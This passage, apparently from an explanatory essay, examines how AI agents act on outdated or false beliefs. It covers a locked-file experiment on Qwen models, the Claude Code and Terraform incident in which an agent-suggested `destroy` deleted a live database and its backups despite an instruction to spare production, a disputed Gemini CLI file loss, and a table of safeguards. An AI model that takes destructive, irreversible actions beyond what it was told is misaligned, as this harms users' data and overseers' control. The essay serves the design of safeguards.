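- It acts on an outdated fact. It saw last week that the photos were already on the drive, so it skips step 1, but the owner has since erased the drive. This is a missed update.
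- It assumes that a step succeeded. The drive was full and the copy failed, but the agent carries on as if the copies existed. In effect it has made a spurious change, by applying the effects of an action that never happened.
- It misses what else the command touches. The laptop synchronises its photos with the owner's phone, so deleting them from one deletes them from both. This is an indirect effect.

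The opposite error can be almost harmless. If the agent wrongly believes that the copy failed, it copies the photos again and wastes a few minutes.

### Errors with and without a signal

How much harm an error does depends largely on whether the environment reports it and whether a later action can undo it.

| | A later action can undo it | Nothing can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported at once | The agent copies files to a drive that isn't plugged in and gets an error message | The agent erases the wrong drive, and the completion message gives that drive's name |
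| Not reported | The agent saves a report in the wrong folder | The agent replaces the only copy of a report with an older version |

A violated precondition is often the least harmful kind of error, because a command that the system refuses usually changes nothing. The agent can read the error message and try something else. A misfiled report is also easy to fix, but only once somebody notices, and by then other people may have relied on an old version.

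Whether an action is reversible also depends on the state. Replacing a file is reversible if a backup exists. Lu and colleagues point out that a cook can add forgotten salt to soup later but can't undo contamination from raw chicken.

Testing a plan in a simulation may not reveal its errors. If a language model simulates the environment, it can return a wrong state with no sign of a mistake.

### Moving locked files

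*Computation, Not Memory* describes an experiment on agents whose information goes out of date while they work. A small simulated file system contains three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end.

The first message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file and reports which file, but not whether it is now locked. If beta.log started unlocked and the job has toggled it once, the agent can either infer that it is now locked or run a command to check.

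The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with written reasoning switched on or off. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a log file or the report targeted a locked file. With reasoning, this fell to about 2%. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%, depending on how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt.

To find out what the commands depended on, the researchers built pairs of histories that differ only in whether one log file starts locked. The job then toggles that file's lock once, so it ends up locked if it started unlocked, and vice versa. The model chooses one command for each history. The table shows the number of pairs in which it chose to move the file, out of 122 for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B.

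| Reasoning before the command | Qwen3-8B, file now locked | Qwen3-8B, file now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| The model's own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other history | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to follow the outdated value from the first message. It moved the file 21 times, and the file was locked in 17 of those cases. With its own reasoning, it moved the file 41 times, and only 4 of those moves broke the rule.

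For the last row, the researchers took the reasoning that the model had written for the history where the file is now unlocked and inserted it into the history where the file is now locked. Qwen3-8B then moved the locked file in 39 pairs, compared with 37 for the unlocked file after the same reasoning. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history affected the decision in at most two pairs. The model had the correct information in its prompt but acted on the conclusion of the inserted reasoning. A mistake in the reasoning can therefore lead directly to a bad command.

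Qwen3.5-9B's own reasoning, by contrast, nearly eliminated moves of the locked file but did not increase moves of the unlocked one, and swapping the reasoning had little effect. In simpler pairs, where no toggle affected the file, swapped reasoning did change both models' actions. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs with swapped reasoning and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, although neither did so in any pair with its own reasoning.

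An agent's notes can also go out of date. In 75 histories, the agent had correctly written that a log file was unlocked, and a toggle then locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the prompt contained its notes and in 10 when it didn't. With both new reasoning and the notes, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the job had toggled the same file before, so the model may have mistaken the latest announcement for an earlier one. In a fresh run, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 when the researchers labelled each announcement with its position in the sequence.

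Old reasoning can still help in longer episodes, however. Over 16 turns, keeping all of it in the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's share of rule-breaking attempts from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model also reasoned at every turn.

Outdated facts explain few of the errors in the ordinary episodes. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it broke the rule 112 times on log files. In 106 of these cases, the model only had to apply the rule, because the latest explicit information was that the file was locked and nothing had toggled it since.

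Supplying the correct state didn't solve this either. In a separate test, an accurate table of every lock just before the command reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 49% of attempts to 32%, while its own reasoning reduced it to 6%. Filler text as long as the reasoning hardly helped. As with the car wash, a model can have the relevant fact and still not use it.

These results come from one task with four files and from two models by the same developer, both much smaller than the models behind most commercial agents. The swap also inserts reasoning that the model wouldn't normally have written for that history. The experiment shows how an outdated fact or a faulty conclusion can lead to a bad command, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real use.

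### The missing Terraform state file

Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, such as servers and databases. It records what it manages in a state file, and it treats anything missing from that file as if it didn't exist, much as STRIPS treats any fact missing from a state as false. The command `plan` lists the changes Terraform would make, `apply` makes them, and `destroy` deletes all the infrastructure recorded in the state file.

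Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data and machine learning. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website from a new laptop when it deleted the first site's database. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, gives the sequence:

1. Grigorev wanted the two sites to share some infrastructure to save money. Claude Code advised him to create a separate Terraform project, but he decided against it.
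2. Claude Code ran `plan`, which listed about a hundred new resources instead of the five or six he expected. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform was preparing to create the existing site again. Grigorev had switched off permission checks, and Claude Code had already started applying the changes when he stopped it.
3. He told Claude Code to delete only the new resources, leave production (the live site) alone and show him the list first. Some resources wouldn't delete cleanly, so it began removing them one by one.
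4. Meanwhile, he copied the real state file from his old computer in a zip archive. Claude Code unpacked it into the folder Terraform was using, which Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude Code suggested running `destroy` instead of deleting the resources individually. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. But the state file now described production, so Terraform deleted the live site and its database.
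6. He went to restore the nightly backup and found that it had disappeared along with the database.

AWS, the Amazon service that hosted the site, still had a copy of the backup, but Grigorev couldn't see it. He upgraded his support contract to report the problem, and AWS took 24 hours to make the copy available. Nolan (2026) reports the same loss and recovery in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, a Fortune article that includes comments from Grigorev.

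Before step 4, `destroy` would have targeted only what the new state file listed, which is what Grigorev wanted. Unpacking the archive changed nothing in the cloud, but it changed what the next `destroy` would delete. Someone who thought of it only as copying a file would miss this indirect effect. The loss of the backups was another indirect effect, and Grigorev hadn't known that deleting a managed database on AWS could cause it.

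Terraform did exactly what the command required, so there was no error to report. Grigorev found the problem when he refreshed the website and it wouldn't load.

The interview doesn't make clear why Claude Code suggested `destroy`. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so its history probably contained the information it needed, as in the locked-file experiment. But Grigorev also overlooked the change, and he doesn't blame Claude. The incident shows how a person and an agent can make this mistake together, but it isn't evidence of how often agents make it alone.

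In a better-known but much less certain case from July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, had lost his files. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent tried to create a folder, didn't detect the failure, and moved the files there anyway. Windows then supposedly gave every file the same name, so each one overwrote the last.

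Nobody has confirmed this explanation. If it is correct, the incident is a clear example of assuming that a step succeeded. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* attributes the account to Gupta and lists only one news report. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, a commenter quotes Gupta's admission that he knew almost nothing about the Windows commands and had used AI to write the analysis. Another commenter claims that Windows would have refused to move several files to a single file name.

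### Predicting side effects and avoiding them

The frame problem has a counterpart in AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. If the robot's objective includes only moving the box, it has no reason to avoid the vase. A designer can't list everything in the room that the robot should leave alone, just as someone describing an action can't list everything it leaves unchanged.

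One of the two problems lies in the agent's objective and the other in its predictions. A robot could correctly predict that it will break the vase and still break it because its objective doesn't penalize doing so. Another robot could have clear instructions to protect the vase but break it because it didn't foresee the collision. Grigorev's case is more like the second robot's, since he had explicitly told Claude Code to leave production alone.

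As one remedy, the 2016 paper considers penalising an agent for its impact on the world. It is better to measure that impact by comparing the final state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Comparing the final state with the initial one would give the agent an incentive to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it.

But to use this penalty when choosing an action, the agent has to predict accurately what would happen if it acted and what would happen if it didn't. If it doesn't predict that deleting a database also deletes the backups, the predicted penalty won't include the loss of the backups.

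### Can agents correct their own mistakes?

An agent that can observe its environment doesn't have to predict everything correctly, because it can act, look at the result and fix what went wrong. Recent models are also much better at long sequences than the models in older tests. GPT-5, for example, wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps.

Programming suits this approach particularly well because compilers and tests report many errors within seconds. An agent can also notice a mistake without an error message. In the discussion on frontpage, a developer describes how Claude deleted a whole source file while trying to remove one unused function, then noticed and restored the file with an undo command. This worked only because the developer had told it to save a version after every terminal command.

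The argument is convincing for errors that the environment reports and a later action can repair. It is weaker for errors that produce no signal, such as the latent failures that GPT-5.4 left in SIMMER's kitchen even though it received feedback after every action.

A positive signal can also be misleading. Nolan cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI coding solutions that passed a prominent test. She also describes an AI assistant that wrote plausible code based on false assumptions about a company's systems. David Loker of the code review firm CodeRabbit told her that releasing the code would have taken down the company's live database.

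Rare errors also add up if they are irreversible. Suppose an agent takes 20 irreversible actions a day, and 0.1% of them rest on a wrong belief that causes serious damage. If the errors are independent, the chance of damage is about 2% on any one day and 99% over 250 working days. If a check stops 99% of these errors before they take effect, the yearly chance falls to about 5%. These rates are invented, but they show why an agent can look reliable in a short trial and still need protection in regular use.

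### What each safeguard catches

No single safeguard covers all of these errors. The table shows what each one can catch and what it can miss.

| Safeguard | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the state before acting | Outdated facts | Facts the agent doesn't check, and changes made after it looks |
| Dry run | Unexpected changes that the tool can list in advance | Effects outside the tool's own records |
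| Checking the result | Steps that failed or did something else | Nothing obvious, but it may be too late to undo the damage |
| Independent backup | Lost or overwritten data | Harm that isn't data loss, such as a message sent to the wrong person |
| Confirmation by a person | Mistakes that person recognises | False beliefs that the person shares |
| Deletion protection and restricted access | Actions that the agent should never take | Mistakes within what the agent may do |

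Reading the state takes little effort, but agents often skip it, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found with older models. It is safer for the software around the agent to read the relevant facts automatically before any irreversible step. In Grigorev's case, that software would have listed the contents of the state file just before `destroy` ran.

A dry run did expose the first mistake in that incident by listing a hundred resources, but permission checks were off and Claude Code didn't wait for anyone to read the list. A dry run of `destroy` would have listed the production database too, but probably not the backups, which AWS deleted as a consequence.

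Checking the result is most useful between a reversible step and an irreversible one. The photo agent could open the copies on the external drive, or at least compare their number and sizes with the originals, before deleting anything from the laptop. If it checked only after the deletion, it could detect a failed copy but not recover the photos.

Backups protect against errors that nobody anticipated, provided that the action that destroys the data can't also destroy the backups. Grigorev now runs a nightly job that exports the data to storage independent of both the database and Terraform. He can also restore a working database from the exported files on his own computer, which lets him test the backup before he needs it.

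Asking for confirmation wouldn't necessarily have saved Alexey Grigorev's database. In the comments under his account of the deletion, a reader asked whether it would still have happened with an automatic check before sensitive operations. Someone, evidently Grigorev, replied that it most likely would have, because he saw the `destroy` command and was fine with it. He and the agent were relying on the same false belief, so his approval wasn't an independent check. A warning that the command would delete the live course database would have given him a better chance of noticing the mistake than the command's name did.

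Frequent confirmation requests also have drawbacks. Nolan reports that some programmers let agents act without asking because it saves time. Someone who has to approve every harmless command may also stop reading the requests. Asking only before irreversible steps reduces the number of requests, but the software must then recognise which steps are irreversible.

Deletion protection makes the system refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the protection off. In planning terms, it adds a precondition that the environment enforces. A silent, irreversible error then becomes a refused command with an error message, which agents handle much better. Grigorev has since enabled this protection in Terraform and AWS and moved the new site into its own Terraform project.

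Grigorev regards blocking particular commands as a weaker safeguard, because a capable agent can often get the same result another way. A stronger option is to keep the live site in a separate cloud account that the agent can't access. The agent then can't delete the live database even if it is wrong about what a command will do. Grigorev would do this if he had a team for each service, but he considers it too much work for one person and has kept both sites in the same account.
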